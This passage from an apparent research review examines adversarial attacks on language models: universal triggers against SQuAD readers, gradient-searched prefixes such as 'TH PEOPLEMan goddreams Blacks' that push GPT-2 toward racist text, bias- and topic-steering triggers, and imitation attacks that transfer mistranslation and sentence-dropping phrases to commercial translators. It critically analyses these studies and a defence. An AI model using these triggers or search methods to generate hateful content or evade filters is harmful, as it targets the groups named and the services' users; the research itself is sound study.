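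The second part of the shortcut may explain why the triggers repeat question words. The two-model trigger for "where" is "; into where : new york where people where where". An attacker who needs one string for all "where" questions can't know which places or events the questions will mention, but knows they will contain "where". Repeating that word next to the planted answer may be the closest a universal trigger can get to matching the question.

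An attacker who writes new text for each question can tailor it to that question's wording. In *T3*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2019) added "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988" to a passage for the question "Who ended the series in 1989?", and the model's answer changed from Jonathan Powell to Donald Trump. They describe the success rates of the universal triggers as low, but their own method has to generate a new sentence for every question.

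### Word order, position and word statistics

Wallace and colleagues ran several more tests on BiDAF with the two-model triggers. They shuffled the words before and after the planted answer ten times, and also moved the unshuffled triggers to the end of the passage. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Question | Original trigger | Shuffled, average | Shuffled, best | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
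| Why | 31.6 | 1.7 | 6.5 | 37.4 |
| Who | 34.4 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 13.5 |
| When | 39.4 | 21.2 | 38.0 | 13.9 |
| Where | 42.9 | 34.8 | 40.8 | 31.6 |

They report that the best shuffled versions came close to the originals, but this isn't true of the "why" trigger, which depended heavily on its exact order. The "who" and "where" triggers lost less, perhaps because they repeat the same word several times, so shuffling changes them less. Moving the triggers to the end raised the success rate for "why" but more than halved it for "who" and "when".

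Finally, the researchers tested whether the triggers exploit dataset artefacts, as "nobody" does in SNLI. They took the four words on either side of each correct answer and used mutual information to rank them by how strongly they were linked to each question type. The results were mixed. "Because" ranked first among words that come before the answers to "why" questions. But "how", which is also in the "why" trigger, never appeared there, and two of the words in the "when" trigger, "bani" and "evergreen", never appeared near the answers to "when" questions.

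For each question type, they then built twenty triggers by choosing randomly from the ten highest-ranked words, and kept the one that worked best on average across five models. On BiDAF, the selected triggers achieved 0.0% for "why", 25.5% for "who", 29.1% for "when" and 19.9% for "where". Only the "who" trigger did much better than the planted answer alone. In SNLI, by contrast, an attacker could do almost as much damage by counting words as by using gradients.

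One likely reason is that the two tasks require different outputs. An SNLI model chooses one of three labels, and a single word can be strongly linked to a label regardless of the rest of the sentence. A SQuAD model chooses a span of text from a passage, so a word such as "because" helps only if it makes the words next to it look like a better answer than everything else in the passage. The test was also fairly weak, because twenty random combinations could easily miss a good one, and ranking words separately ignores phrases and word order, which clearly mattered for "why". The result rules out simple word counts as a full explanation, but the models may still have learned more complex patterns from the data.

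Type matching also comes from the data, but the link is not accidental, because a date usually is the right kind of answer to a "when" question. The models rely too much on type matching when the rest of the question does not fit.

### Conflicting results on BERT

Two later studies tried the triggers on BERT and reached different conclusions. Chen and Durrett (2020), in *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment*, found that the triggers lowered BERT's F1 score by 16.8 points on "why" questions, from 76.5 to 59.7, and by between 8.3 and 9.4 points on the other types. Majumder, Samant and Durrett (2021), in *Model Agnostic Answer Reranking System for Adversarial Question Answering*, report that the triggers did not reduce BERT's performance, but give no figures. They suggest that the triggers failed because the search for them had used BiDAF. That can't explain why Chen and Durrett,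 who also used the base version of BERT, saw a clear effect.

Majumder and colleagues also tested the one-model triggers on a BiDAF model they trained themselves. It still answered 67.3% of "who" questions exactly right, so the planted answer can have succeeded on at most about 33% of them, compared with 48.3% in the original experiment. For "when" questions, the limit is about 25%, compared with 44.0%. Their BiDAF also processed characters, which may have made it behave more like the character model in the transfer test. They describe "appending" the triggers, and if this means putting them at the end of the passage, the change of position could also explain much of the difference.

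## A prefix that made GPT-2 write racist text

A language model can write almost anything, unlike a classifier or a SQuAD model, so an attacker first has to decide what counts as success. *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models* (He and Glass, 2018) wrote a list of offensive replies and searched for inputs that would make a dialogue model produce them. Wallace and colleagues went further and looked for one prefix that would make GPT-2 produce racist text in general.

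### Searching for an input that produces an insult

He and Glass trained LSTM dialogue models on three collections of conversations: chat logs from a help channel for the Ubuntu operating system, telephone calls (Switchboard) and film subtitles (OpenSubtitles). The first two are mostly friendly, while the subtitles contain plenty of abuse. The researchers wrote 200 hostile replies, such as "shut up", and expanded the list to 1,000 with small variations.

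They first let the input vectors take any values. This made the Ubuntu model produce 7.2% of the hostile replies, but such inputs don't correspond to words. When they converted the optimised vectors into real words at the end, the success rate was zero, even for ordinary replies.

He and Glass's final method therefore uses only real words. Like the later trigger search by Wallace and colleagues, it uses gradients to shortlist words and then tests them on the model. It shortlists 100 words per position and makes up to 50 passes from each of ten random starts. However, it searches for a complete new input for each reply, while a trigger has to work with many inputs.

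The table shows the percentage of hostile replies for which the search succeeded on the more easily manipulated of two model designs. In the first column, the model always picks the most likely next word. The other two columns are for models that choose words at random according to their probabilities.

| Training data | Model picks the likeliest words | Average word is likely enough | Every word is likely enough |
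|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 0 | 57.7 | 16.7 |
| Switchboard | 0 | 20.8 | 0.1 |
| OpenSubtitles | 6.6 | 73.5 | 29.4 |

A weak search probably doesn't explain the zeros, at least for Ubuntu, where the same method found inputs for 82.8% of ordinary replies. When He and Glass also required the input to resemble normal language, the rates in the middle column fell only to 49.2%, 19.6% and 60.8%.

"Likely enough" means at least as likely as the average word in real replies from the test data, which for the Ubuntu model is a probability of about 1 in 51. A four-word insult plus the marker that ends the reply could meet this standard with an overall probability of only about 1 in 340 million. Any particular real reply is also very improbable, so the result shows that the model can assign an insult as high a probability as a genuine answer, but not that users would often see one.

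He and Glass trace one threat, "i will kill you", to the training data, in which Ubuntu users often talk about killing processes and some joke about killing each other. With natural-looking inputs, more than 70% of the hostile replies that passed the strictest sampling test did not appear in the training data. The researchers suggest that the model combines familiar phrases into new sentences, and that training never teaches it what not to say.

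### From one sentence to a kind of content

Wallace and colleagues wanted a prefix that would work in front of any user input. No prefix could reliably produce the same sentence every time, because a good language model continues whatever the user wrote. They therefore aimed for text similar to a set of racist examples, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{Y},\;t\sim\mathcal{T}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log\big(1-p(y_i\mid s,\,t,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\big)$$

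$y$ is a text from the set of racist outputs $\mathcal{Y}$, and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. The trigger is $s$, and the user's input $t$ comes from the set $\mathcal{T}$. GPT-2 gives probability $p$ to the next token of $y$ after the trigger, the user's input and the earlier tokens of $y$. As $p$ rises, $1-p$ and its logarithm fall. The sum covers the tokens in a text, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over texts and inputs.

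This loss differs from the usual one for a language model, $-\log p$. Both fall as the racist text becomes more likely, but the published loss gives most weight to tokens that GPT-2 already expects. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the usual loss by 0.69 and the published one by only 0.01. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers the usual loss by 0.05 and the published one by 0.69. The paper does not explain why it uses this loss.

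Nobody can list every racist text or every possible input, so the researchers first used racist tweets for $\mathcal{Y}$ and non-racist tweets for $\mathcal{T}$. They later got similar results with thirty racist statements they had written themselves, averaging ten in length, even when they left out the input $t$. This makes the search much simpler, but the search no longer tests whether the trigger works in front of a user's text.

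The search started with six copies of the token "a". At each position, it ran GPT-2 with each of the 100 best-scoring candidates and kept only the best version, so one pass through the trigger took 600 runs. The result was "TH PEOPLEMan goddreams Blacks".

GPT-2 reads pieces of words, so a trigger's text may not split back into the tokens the search chose. If the search chose "sun" followed by "flower", for example, someone using the trigger would type "sunflower", which GPT-2's software might treat as one token. The model would then receive a sequence the search had not scored. Wallace and colleagues therefore turned the trigger back into text after each replacement and split it into tokens again. They report that the problem rarely affected the search, because the triggers were only three to six tokens long.

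### A hundred samples from each model

Wallace and colleagues generated 100 texts from the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 used in the search and 100 from a 345-million-parameter version. They sampled each token from the model's ten most likely options. They then sorted the texts by hand into four categories.

| Category | 117M model | 345M model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly racist | 63% | 58% |
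| About race but not offensive | 20% | 18% |
| Offensive but not racist | 25% | 21% |
| Neither | 2% | 3% |
| Total | 110% | 100% |

The published racist examples include threats of violence and sweeping insults about Black people, some of which extend to other groups. The examples that are offensive but not racist include crude sexual remarks.

The figures for the smaller model add up to 110%, although each text was supposed to receive only one label. According to the paper's main text, 98% were racial or offensive, which fits the 2% in the last category, so the extra ten points must be in the other three. The 63% is less likely to be a misprint because it also appears in the main text. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are highly subjective, and they report no check by independent annotators. One text they labelled racist is a muddled fake news story about Donald Trump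 and Black Lives Matter, which another reader might have classified differently.

Given only the group name "Blacks", GPT-2 wrote explicitly racist text in 2 of 100 samples. Even allowing for chance, the true rate is unlikely to be much above 7%, so the name alone cannot explain the trigger's result. But the test does not show how the trigger compares with a hostile phrase in plain English, which an attacker could write without any search.

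The paper describes the two models' outputs as having "comparable degrees of explicit racism", and the samples are too small to say more. An approximate 95% interval for the smaller model's rate is

$$0.63 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.63\times0.37}{100}}$$

or 53.5% to 72.5%. The interval for the larger model is 48.3% to 67.7%. The difference of five percentage points has a margin of error of about 13.5 points, so the trigger might be clearly weaker on the larger model or somewhat stronger. Wallace and colleagues would have needed about 730 texts from each model to distinguish a five-point difference from chance. These intervals also assume that every label is correct.

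The larger model's texts were more fluent, and the search had not used that model's gradients. Transfer between two sizes of GPT-2 is a fairly easy test, though, because the two models share a design and training data.

A more serious gap is that all 200 texts came from the trigger alone, with no user input. Many continue directly from the group name, making it the subject of the first sentence. In an actual attack, the user's words would come after the name, and GPT-2 would continue from those words instead. The paper gives two examples, with the inputs "my mother" and "yesterday". In one the narrator admits to being racist, and the other is an offensive rant. They show that the attack can work with user input, but Wallace and colleagues did not measure how often it does, so the 63% is not a success rate for a universal attack.

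### How often ordinary prompts produce toxic text

GPT-2 sometimes writes offensive text without a trigger. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happens. They had GPT-2 write 25 short continuations for each of about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages, and scored them with Perspective, the Google service that Gil and colleagues had attacked. They counted a text as toxic if its score was at least 0.5.

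Their main figures give the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations is toxic, so they can't be compared directly with the 63%. If every continuation had the same chance $q$ of being toxic, the chance of at least one would be $1-(1-q)^{25}$. Solving for $q$ gives the last column. Because some openings are much riskier than others, the true average rates for the two kinds of opening are at least as high as these values.

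| Text given to GPT-2 | At least one toxic text in 25 | Implied rate per text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 1.6% |
| Non-toxic opening | 48% | at least 2.6% |
| Toxic opening | 88% | at least 8.1% |

The trigger's 63% is far above what GPT-2 produced with no prompt. It is harder to tell whether the trigger is worse than an ordinary toxic opening, because the average rate for those could be anywhere between 8.1% and 88%. The studies also measured different things. Perspective scores text for rude or disrespectful language of any kind. Gehman and colleagues limited each continuation to 20 tokens, whereas many of the texts that Wallace and colleagues published are much longer and so have more room for offensive content.

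Perspective scores would not reliably show how toxic the trigger's outputs are. According to Gehman and colleagues, toxicity detectors tend to overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions minority groups, and nearly every output from this trigger starts by mentioning one. They also compared Perspective with their own judgements of 100 GPT-2 texts and found 80% agreement, lower than the 88% for human-written text.

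An attacker may not need gradients to find harmful prompts. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 openings that led each of the five unmodified language models they tested, including GPT-3, to produce at least one text with a toxicity score of 0.9. Many of these openings were toxic themselves, but others looked harmless and contained an opening quotation mark or an unfinished expression such as "full of". Unlike a universal trigger, each opening is the start of a particular sentence and isn't meant to work in front of other text.

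The models probably learned such language from their training data. By Perspective's measure, 4.3% of the documents used to train GPT-2 were toxic. At least 63,000 of the training documents had been shared on Reddit forums that the site later banned or restricted. The trigger seems to make GPT-2 more likely to write in a style it had already learned.

### Triggers that raise or lower bias

In *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020) adapted the trigger search to change how GPT-2 describes particular groups. They prompted the model with sentence openings such as "The woman was described as" and judged each continuation by its *regard*, meaning how it makes people see the person described. For example, a sentence about a kind man who died alone is sad but shows high regard for him.

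Let $F(r,d)$ be the total log-probability that GPT-2 gives to a set of sample texts with regard $r$ when they follow the trigger and a prompt about group $d$. To make the model negative about group $d_1$ and positive about group $d_2$, the search looks for the trigger that maximises

$$F(\text{neg},d_1)+F(\text{pos},d_2)-F(\text{pos},d_1)-F(\text{neg},d_2)$$

The first two terms encourage the descriptions the attacker wants, and the other two discourage the opposite ones. To reduce bias, the researchers changed the terms so that the search encouraged neutral and positive descriptions of both groups and discouraged negative ones.

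This experiment included the prompts in both the search and the evaluation. Sheng and colleagues generated 1,000 texts for each group under each condition and labeled their regard with three BERT-based classifiers. The triggers could strengthen or reverse GPT-2's existing biases. Those meant to reduce bias narrowed the gap in negative descriptions between all three pairs of groups. Human annotators checked 100 texts from each condition and found similar patterns, with a correlation of 0.69 between the human and automatic averages.

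The triggers also changed the topic of GPT-2's text. After one that contained the words "Ministers" and "UNESCO", GPT-2 often wrote about international relations. Another contained "Konami", "Overwatch" and "GAME" and led to text about games. A bias-reducing trigger led to text about photography and nature. It may have reduced negative descriptions partly by moving GPT-2 to a more pleasant topic, without making the model fairer on topics such as crime.

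Sheng and colleagues also tested DialoGPT, a dialogue model based on GPT-2, with questions about people with typically Black or White names. On a scale where negative regard counts as −1 and positive as 1, the average was 0.30 for Black names and 0.37 for White names. With a bias-reducing trigger, the averages rose to 0.53 and 0.52, so the gap fell from 0.07 to 0.01. For names not used in the search for the trigger, it fell from 0.08 to 0.02. The trigger's words could again appear in the answers. One trigger started with "MIT", and DialoGPT answered a question about Shanice by calling her a professor at MIT.

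The evidence for the original gap is weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers randomly divided the names into two groups 100 times, and the gap between the groups had a standard deviation of 0.03. The observed gap of 0.07 is therefore about 2.3 standard deviations from zero, which would happen by chance roughly 2% of the time. The paper reports 22.7 standard deviations and a probability of $1.7\times10^{-114}$. The researchers seem to have divided the standard deviation by the square root of the number of random divisions, which would make the result look stronger as they ran more divisions.

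*ROBBIE* (2023) describes a later version of the same idea, meant to reduce bias. A classifier labels the model's existing outputs as desirable or undesirable, and the method then searches for a prefix that makes the desirable ones more likely.

### Steering the topic and the stance

Heidenreich and Williams (2021), in *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, tested whether the method could make GPT-2 write about other subjects and take a chosen side. The four subjects were the shape of the Earth, vaccine safety, human-caused climate change and PizzaGate, a debunked conspiracy theory. They used the same search settings as Wallace and colleagues, but reported that the earlier team had used 32 racist statements, not thirty.

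For each of four claims, they ran searches with target statements that were in favour, against or mixed. The claims were that the Earth is flat, vaccines are safe, climate change is caused by humans and PizzaGate is real. They found 50 triggers for each of the twelve combinations of claim and stance, and generated 20 texts with each trigger, or 12,000 texts in all. The table shows the average percentage of texts that were about the intended subject, with the best trigger's result in brackets.

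| Subject | Statements in favour | Mixed | Statements against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat Earth | 17 (75) | 19 (70) | 6 (55) |
| Vaccines | 88 (100) | 83 (100) | 85 (100) |
| PizzaGate | 17 (50) | 50 (95) | 39 (90) |
| Climate change | 85 (100) | 86 (100) | 73 (100) |

Wallace and colleagues published results for one GPT-2 trigger and do not say how many searches they ran to find it. Given the large gaps between average and best results, their 63% for the racist trigger may be much better than a typical search would achieve. Heidenreich and Williams's best results are also somewhat inflated, because they picked the best of 50 triggers using only 20 texts from each.

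Some of these triggers resemble a jumbled ordinary prompt. For example, "Historical theories earth sphericalitionally==" reliably led to text about the shape of the Earth. Heidenreich and Williams do not report how often a plain prompt such as "vaccine safety" would have kept GPT-2 on the subject, so it is unclear how much the search helped. Some fragments were less closely related to the subject. On their conference poster, Heidenreich and Williams list "Hitler" and "Illuminati" among the common fragments in flat-Earth triggers, perhaps because GPT-2 had learned to associate different conspiracy theories with each other.

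Controlling the stance was much harder. Texts about climate change tended to say that humans cause it, and texts about vaccines tended to oppose them, even when the target statements took the other side. Opposing statements at most weakened these tendencies. One search used statements denying that humans cause climate change, but it found a trigger that was better at producing text blaming humans than any trigger from the searches meant to produce such text. The researchers had more control over the stance on PizzaGate and the flat Earth, but their triggers produced text on those subjects less often.

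### Taking the racist trigger apart

In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) gave the original GPT-2 trigger to OPT-350M, a language model that Meta released in 2022. The model also produced racist and offensive text. This is a stronger kind of transfer than between two sizes of GPT-2, because a different company trained OPT-350M, but the results can't be compared because the paper doesn't report how often the trigger worked. The researchers also note that the models on which they saw transfer split text into tokens in the same way.

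They then removed words from the front of the trigger, which made racist output less common. The group name alone did not produce it. They also tried all 24 orders of the trigger's four words. Five of the six orders that ended with the group name produced coherent racist text, compared with one of the other eighteen.

Wallace and colleagues had already found that replacing "Blacks" with the name of another group still produced offensive text. Subhash and colleagues confirmed this with several ethnic and religious groups and found the same for nationalities. But when they replaced the name with each of 100 random English words, only five produced problematic text. The rest of the trigger seems to make the text hostile toward whatever group the last word names.

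This makes the missing test with user inputs more important. When a user's text follows the trigger, the group name is no longer the last thing the model reads. The word-order experiment suggests that the attack could then become much weaker, but it did not test this directly, since it moved the name among nonsense words. Subhash and colleagues also caution that all these tests used one trigger.

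### A geometric explanation

Subhash and colleagues propose that a trigger works because the model represents it much like the text the attacker wants. The trigger looks like nonsense to a person, but its representation in the model would be similar to those of meaningful racist sentences, so the model would continue it as it would continue one of those sentences.

To test this, they compared the trigger and three variants with nine other groups of sentences. These included the racist statements used in the search, other racist sentences, positive sentences about various groups, and sentences about climate change. They ran each sentence through the smaller GPT-2 and averaged the vectors from its last layer, which gave 768 numbers per sentence. They then reduced these to three dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep similar items close together. The triggers appeared near both sets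 of racist sentences and away from the others.

Subhash and colleagues found that the pattern was fairly stable when they changed UMAP's settings, used four measures of distance, or kept as many as 250 dimensions. But all these comparisons relied on UMAP, and two other dimensionality reduction methods gave less useful results. The researchers acknowledge that dimensionality reduction may give an incomplete picture, and they did not report the distances between the original vectors.

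They repeated the analysis with a flat-Earth trigger from Heidenreich and Williams and an anti-vaccination trigger of their own. Both triggers were close to their target texts, but also to sentences that took the opposite side on the same subject. GPT-2's output sometimes took the opposite side too. These results fit the finding that triggers control the topic better than the stance, and suggest the distances mostly reflect the topic.

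The closeness may also be a result of the search rather than the reason the trigger works. GPT-2 calculates next-token probabilities from its last layer, and the search selects triggers that make racist statements probable, so the last-layer vectors for the trigger and those statements might well end up similar. A more demanding test would compare successful triggers with failed ones on the same subject. Heidenreich and Williams produced 600 triggers with widely varying success rates, and if the geometric explanation is right, the ones that failed should lie further from their target texts.

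## Transfer to commercial translation services

In 2019, the GPT-2 trigger and the SNLI trigger "nobody" transferred to models closely related to those used to find them. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) tried a harder kind of transfer, attacking the English-to-German services of Google, Bing and Systran when they could see only the systems' translations.

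Gil and colleagues had already changed the output of a commercial toxicity detector, but with separate edits for each comment. Wallace, Stern and Song also wanted phrases that would disrupt the translation of any sentence. They trained a model to copy each service rather than rely on an available model being similar enough.

### Copying a service from its translations

In an *imitation attack*, the attacker submits ordinary sentences in the source language to the service, collects the translations, and trains a new model on the resulting pairs. This is distillation, as in DistFlip, but the attacker does not know the service's training data and receives only finished translations, without probabilities.

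The researchers used the English half of WMT14, a public set of about 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs. They trained a separate Transformer, the type of network behind BERT and GPT-2, to copy each service.

The data for one copy of a commercial translation model could cost as little as $10, by one estimate. This assumes that the attacker automatically enters the sentences into a service's free online demo. At five seconds per sentence, the work takes about 6,200 machine hours, and the lowest price found for a cloud computer was $0.0016 an hour. Paying for the official interfaces would have cost $12,803 at Google or $6,000 at Bing. None of these figures includes the cost of training the copy.

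### How close the copies came

Wallace, Stern and Song measured the copies with BLEU, the overlap score from the earlier translation experiments. With one translation as the reference, the score of another is

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times B \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of single words in the translation that also occur in the reference, $p_2$ is the share of two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four-word sequences. $B$ is 1 unless the translation is shorter than the reference, in which case $B$ lowers the score.

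Suppose the reference is "other places around the country had similar rooms." and the translation has "in" instead of "around". Counting the full stop as a word, 8 of 9 single words match, as do 6 of 8 two-word sequences, 4 of 7 three-word sequences and 3 of 6 four-word sequences. The BLEU score is 66, although the meaning has hardly changed.

The table compares the services and their copies with human translations.

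| Test sentences | System | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Service | 32.0 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| News | Copy | 31.5 | 32.4 | 27.6 |
| TED talks | Service | 32.0 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| TED talks | Copy | 31.1 | 32.0 | 31.4 |

The copies scored within 0.6 BLEU of the services on the main test, which used news text, and within 0.9 on TED talks. Google's Nepali-to-English service scored 22.1 and its copy scored 22.0, far above the 15.1 of the best public system.

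A gap of 0.6 BLEU is very small. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared BLEU with human judgements of thousands of pairs of translation systems. When two systems differed by about 0.5 BLEU, people preferred the higher-scoring one only about 55% of the time. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) found that differences in how researchers prepare the text could change a single system's score by up to 1.8 points, so the comparison is useful only if the service and the copy were scored in the same way.

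Two systems can get the same score and still make different mistakes. Google and Systran both scored 32.0 on TED talks, although neither was trained to copy the other. A better measure for an attacker is the BLEU score between the copy's translations and the service's own, which on news was 65.6 for Google, 67.7 for Bing and 69.0 for Systran.

For comparison, Wallace, Stern and Song trained two Transformers on the same German-to-English data from different random starting points. The two models' translations had a BLEU score of 62.1 when compared with each other. A third model, trained to copy one of their own systems, scored 69.7 against that system. A copy with a different design, trained on different sentences, scored 63.2, hardly more than the two independently trained models. Yet its score against human translations was only 0.8 below the original system's. A copy can therefore translate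 almost as well as the original without closely reproducing its behaviour.

### Attacks on single sentences

The researchers used gradients from their copy of each service to score replacement tokens, as HotFlip does. For each position, they ran the copy on the 50 best candidates and kept the one with the lowest loss. They then submitted the finished text to the real service.

Two of the four attacks need a new search for each sentence. One of these, the *targeted flip*, changes a few input tokens to replace one chosen word in the translation with another. In one example, a person says they are going to die because it is over 100°F. Changing 100°F to 102°F led Google to give the temperature as 22°C (72°F) in its German translation.

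In the other attack, *malicious nonsense*, the attacker starts with a sentence such as "I will kill you" and replaces as many tokens as possible without changing the copy's translation. Google translated "miei llll going ro tobobombier the Land" into a German sentence meaning "I will bomb the country". A filter that checks only the English text might miss the threat, although a person can still make out parts of it.

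The researchers tested both attacks on the same 200 news sentences. In the targeted flips, they tried to replace a randomly chosen German word with its antonym. They did not let the search insert the antonym or its synonyms, because the changed translation would then have been correct. The transfer rate is the percentage of attacks that worked on the copy and also worked on the service.

| Attack | Service | Worked on the copy | Transfer rate | Worked on both, share of all sentences |
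|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted flip | Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 19.3% |
| Targeted flip | Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 9.5% |
| Targeted flip | Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 17.7% |
| Malicious nonsense | Google | 88.0% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| Malicious nonsense | Bing | 90.5% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| Malicious nonsense | Systran | 91.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |

Most attacks that fooled a copy failed on the service it imitated. That matters less to an attacker who needs only one bad translation and can check results on a public website. An attacker with ten successful flips against the Google copy could expect about two to work on Google's own service.

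The test of malicious nonsense used news sentences, so its figures measure how often a garbled sentence kept its translation, not how often a service produced a threat. The search changed only 29% to 37% of the tokens, so much of each sentence was still intact. For the flips, it changed 10% to 13% of the tokens, but the paper reports no check with human readers that the altered sentences kept their meaning.

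### Phrases that work on any sentence

The other two attacks are universal. The researchers appended seven random tokens to a batch of sentences and improved the tokens using the average gradient, much as in the 2019 trigger search. One attack raises and the other lowers the same loss, which measures how unlikely the copy's original translation becomes once the tokens are appended.

An *untargeted universal trigger* is a phrase that changes the translation as much as possible. For Systran, a search for such a phrase found the German word "Siehe" ("see", as in "see also"), repeated seven times. When this phrase followed "I heard machine translation is now superhuman", Systran returned German sentences about manuscripts coming to the fore.

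Wallace, Stern and Song measured the effect by comparing Systran's translations before and after they added the phrase, which gave a BLEU score of 5.46. Two sets of seven random tokens gave scores of 62.2 and 58.8, so adding text does not by itself explain the low score.

The paper's description of this score contains a slip. It says that a translation which kept all the original text and merely added words would score 100, because the researchers left out the length penalty $B$. But if the original translation is the reference, as the paper also says, any added words lower the score. An intact 20-word translation with seven extra words would score about 72. Some of the drop with random tokens may therefore just reflect a longer translation. Extra words are very unlikely to explain the 5.46, because an intact 20-word translation would need more than 300 of them to score that low. (The researchers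 may also have swapped the two texts when they calculated the score, in which case the claim about 100 would be right.)

It is less clear how much the gradient search contributed. The copy used one vocabulary for both languages, so the search could put a German word in an English sentence. Perhaps seven repetitions of almost any German word would confuse Systran. The researchers tested only random tokens, so their results can't rule this out.

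Lowering the loss produces a *universal suffix dropper*. If adding a phrase leaves the translation unchanged, the translation must omit the phrase. Bing often also dropped the text after the phrase ", kostenfrei übrigens categories ņstrian hl SM", in which the German words mean "free of charge" and "by the way". For example, it translated a sentence about Donald Trump's birth in New York but left out the phrase and the words after it, "the secret code is HX532".

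The researchers paired each of ten encyclopedia-style openings with each of ten endings that resembled secret messages, and put the phrase between them. Bing dropped both the phrase and the ending, or replaced them with punctuation, in 76 of the 100 combinations. Each opening and ending appears ten times, so the combinations are not independent tests. The paper gives no figure for random tokens in this experiment.

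The researchers measured each universal attack on only one service, citing the computation required and the need to check results by hand. They write that all three services were vulnerable to the different attacks, but they give no rates for "Siehe" on Google or Bing, or for the suffix dropper on Google or Systran. The evidence that one phrase works on many inputs is fairly strong, but they report no measurement of whether the same phrase works on several services.

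### Why similarity between models matters

Instead of imitating a commercial service, an attacker could train a translation model on public data, as Wallace, Stern and Song did with WMT14's human translations. Attacks built on that model transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, which they call about half the imitation model's rate. They do not say which attack this was, but "about half" fits malicious nonsense better than targeted flips, since the imitation model's rates were 17.5% and 22.0% respectively.

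The two models had the same type of network and learned from the same English sentences, but differed mainly in whether the German translations came from human translators or from Google. Learning from Google's translations apparently gave the copy some of Google's particular weaknesses as well as its general skill at translation.

But 8.8% is well above zero, so models with similar designs that learn the same language pair seem to share some weaknesses even when neither has copied the other. The researchers also found that the services scored about equally well on WMT14's training and test sentences, which suggests that they had not trained on this dataset.

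Other work also suggests that transfer depends on how alike two models are. He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, copied BERT-based text classifiers and used the copies' gradients to decide where to put typos. They varied the size of BERT on each side, with AG News as the task:

| Original model | Copy | Copy's accuracy | Original's errors on altered texts |
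|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 91.0% | 59.3% |
| Base | Base | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| Large | Base | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| Base | Large | 90.7% | 37.2% |

All four copies were about equally accurate, but attacks transferred best when the two models were the same size. Like BLEU, accuracy on normal text is a weak predictor of how useful a copy is to an attacker.

Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase*, studied transfer without imitation. They paraphrased English sentences and tested the results on eight public translation systems. An attack counted as successful only if the translations lost proportionally more quality than the English sentences lost meaning. When the attacker had no human translations, paraphrases chosen on one system succeeded on another in only 2 of 56 pairs. Paraphrases chosen using seven systems succeeded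 on the eighth in 4 of 8 cases. The stricter standard and the lack of gradients make these results hard to compare with the 8.8%, but combining several models may be an alternative to copying the target.

### A defence that misleads the copy

A provider can try to make its service harder to copy, and therefore harder to attack, by returning translations that are less useful for training a copy. Wallace, Stern and Song proposed a defence that sometimes replaces the normal translation with another good one, chosen to push the copy's training in the wrong direction.

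For each input $x$, the service first produces its normal translation $y$ and 100 alternatives. It discards those whose BLEU score against $y$ is below a threshold. From the rest, it picks

$$\tilde{y} = \arg\min_{y'} \; \cos\big(\nabla_{\theta} L(x, y'),\; \nabla_{\theta} L(x, y)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the copy's parameters and $L$ is its training loss. Each gradient determines how the copy would change if it trained on that translation, so the service picks the alternative that would change the copy in the most different direction. The provider can't see the attacker's model, so it estimates the gradients with ten saved versions of a Transformer of its own. If no alternative is close enough to $y$, or if the directions differ too little, it returns $y$. This happened for 62% to 73% of the training sentences.

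The researchers tested the defence on their own German-to-English system, using malicious nonsense built from 400 sentences. A lower threshold lets the service mislead the copy more, but may also make the service's translations worse.

| Lowest BLEU allowed against the normal translation | BLEU between copy and original | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69.7 | 38.0% |
| 90 | 63.9 | 32.5% |
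| 80 | 57.8 | 29.5% |
| 70 | 53.5 | 27.0% |

Transfer will probably never fall to zero. In one experiment, 11.5% of attacks transferred between two Transformers trained on separate halves of the same dataset. If this is a rough floor, copying added 26.5 percentage points to the transfer rate, and the defence removed 5.5 to 11 of those points (about 20% to 40%), leaving most of the attacker's advantage.

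The defence also makes the provider's translations worse. In one setting, the service's BLEU score fell from 34.6 to 33.8, while the copy's fell from 34.5 to 32.7. Producing 100 alternatives and computing their gradients takes extra computing power for every request, including those from honest users. The defence does nothing against someone who trains on public data and never queries the service.

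The test may also have favoured the defence. The copy had the same design as the models the provider used to estimate the gradients, and the researchers do not report results for an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it.

He and colleagues found a similar trade-off for classifiers. When they added heavy noise to the probabilities that an AG News classifier returned, its error rate on altered texts fell from 47.5% to 20.0%, but its normal accuracy dropped from 94.5% to 76.4%. Returning only the label lowered the error rate to 33.0% without reducing accuracy. This second measure can't help translation services, which already return only the text.

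### The services of April 2020

Wallace, Stern and Song reported the weaknesses to Google, Bing and Systran, sent them the proposed defence, and deleted the data and models from the imitation experiments. Their screenshots show the attacks working in April 2020, and they posted the first version of the paper on 30 April. The paper does not report whether the companies changed anything in response, and the success rates may not apply to later versions of the services.

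AVID's *Attack on Machine Translation Service* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists dropped sentences as a problem on the Google and Systran websites, but the paper gives a rate only for Bing.

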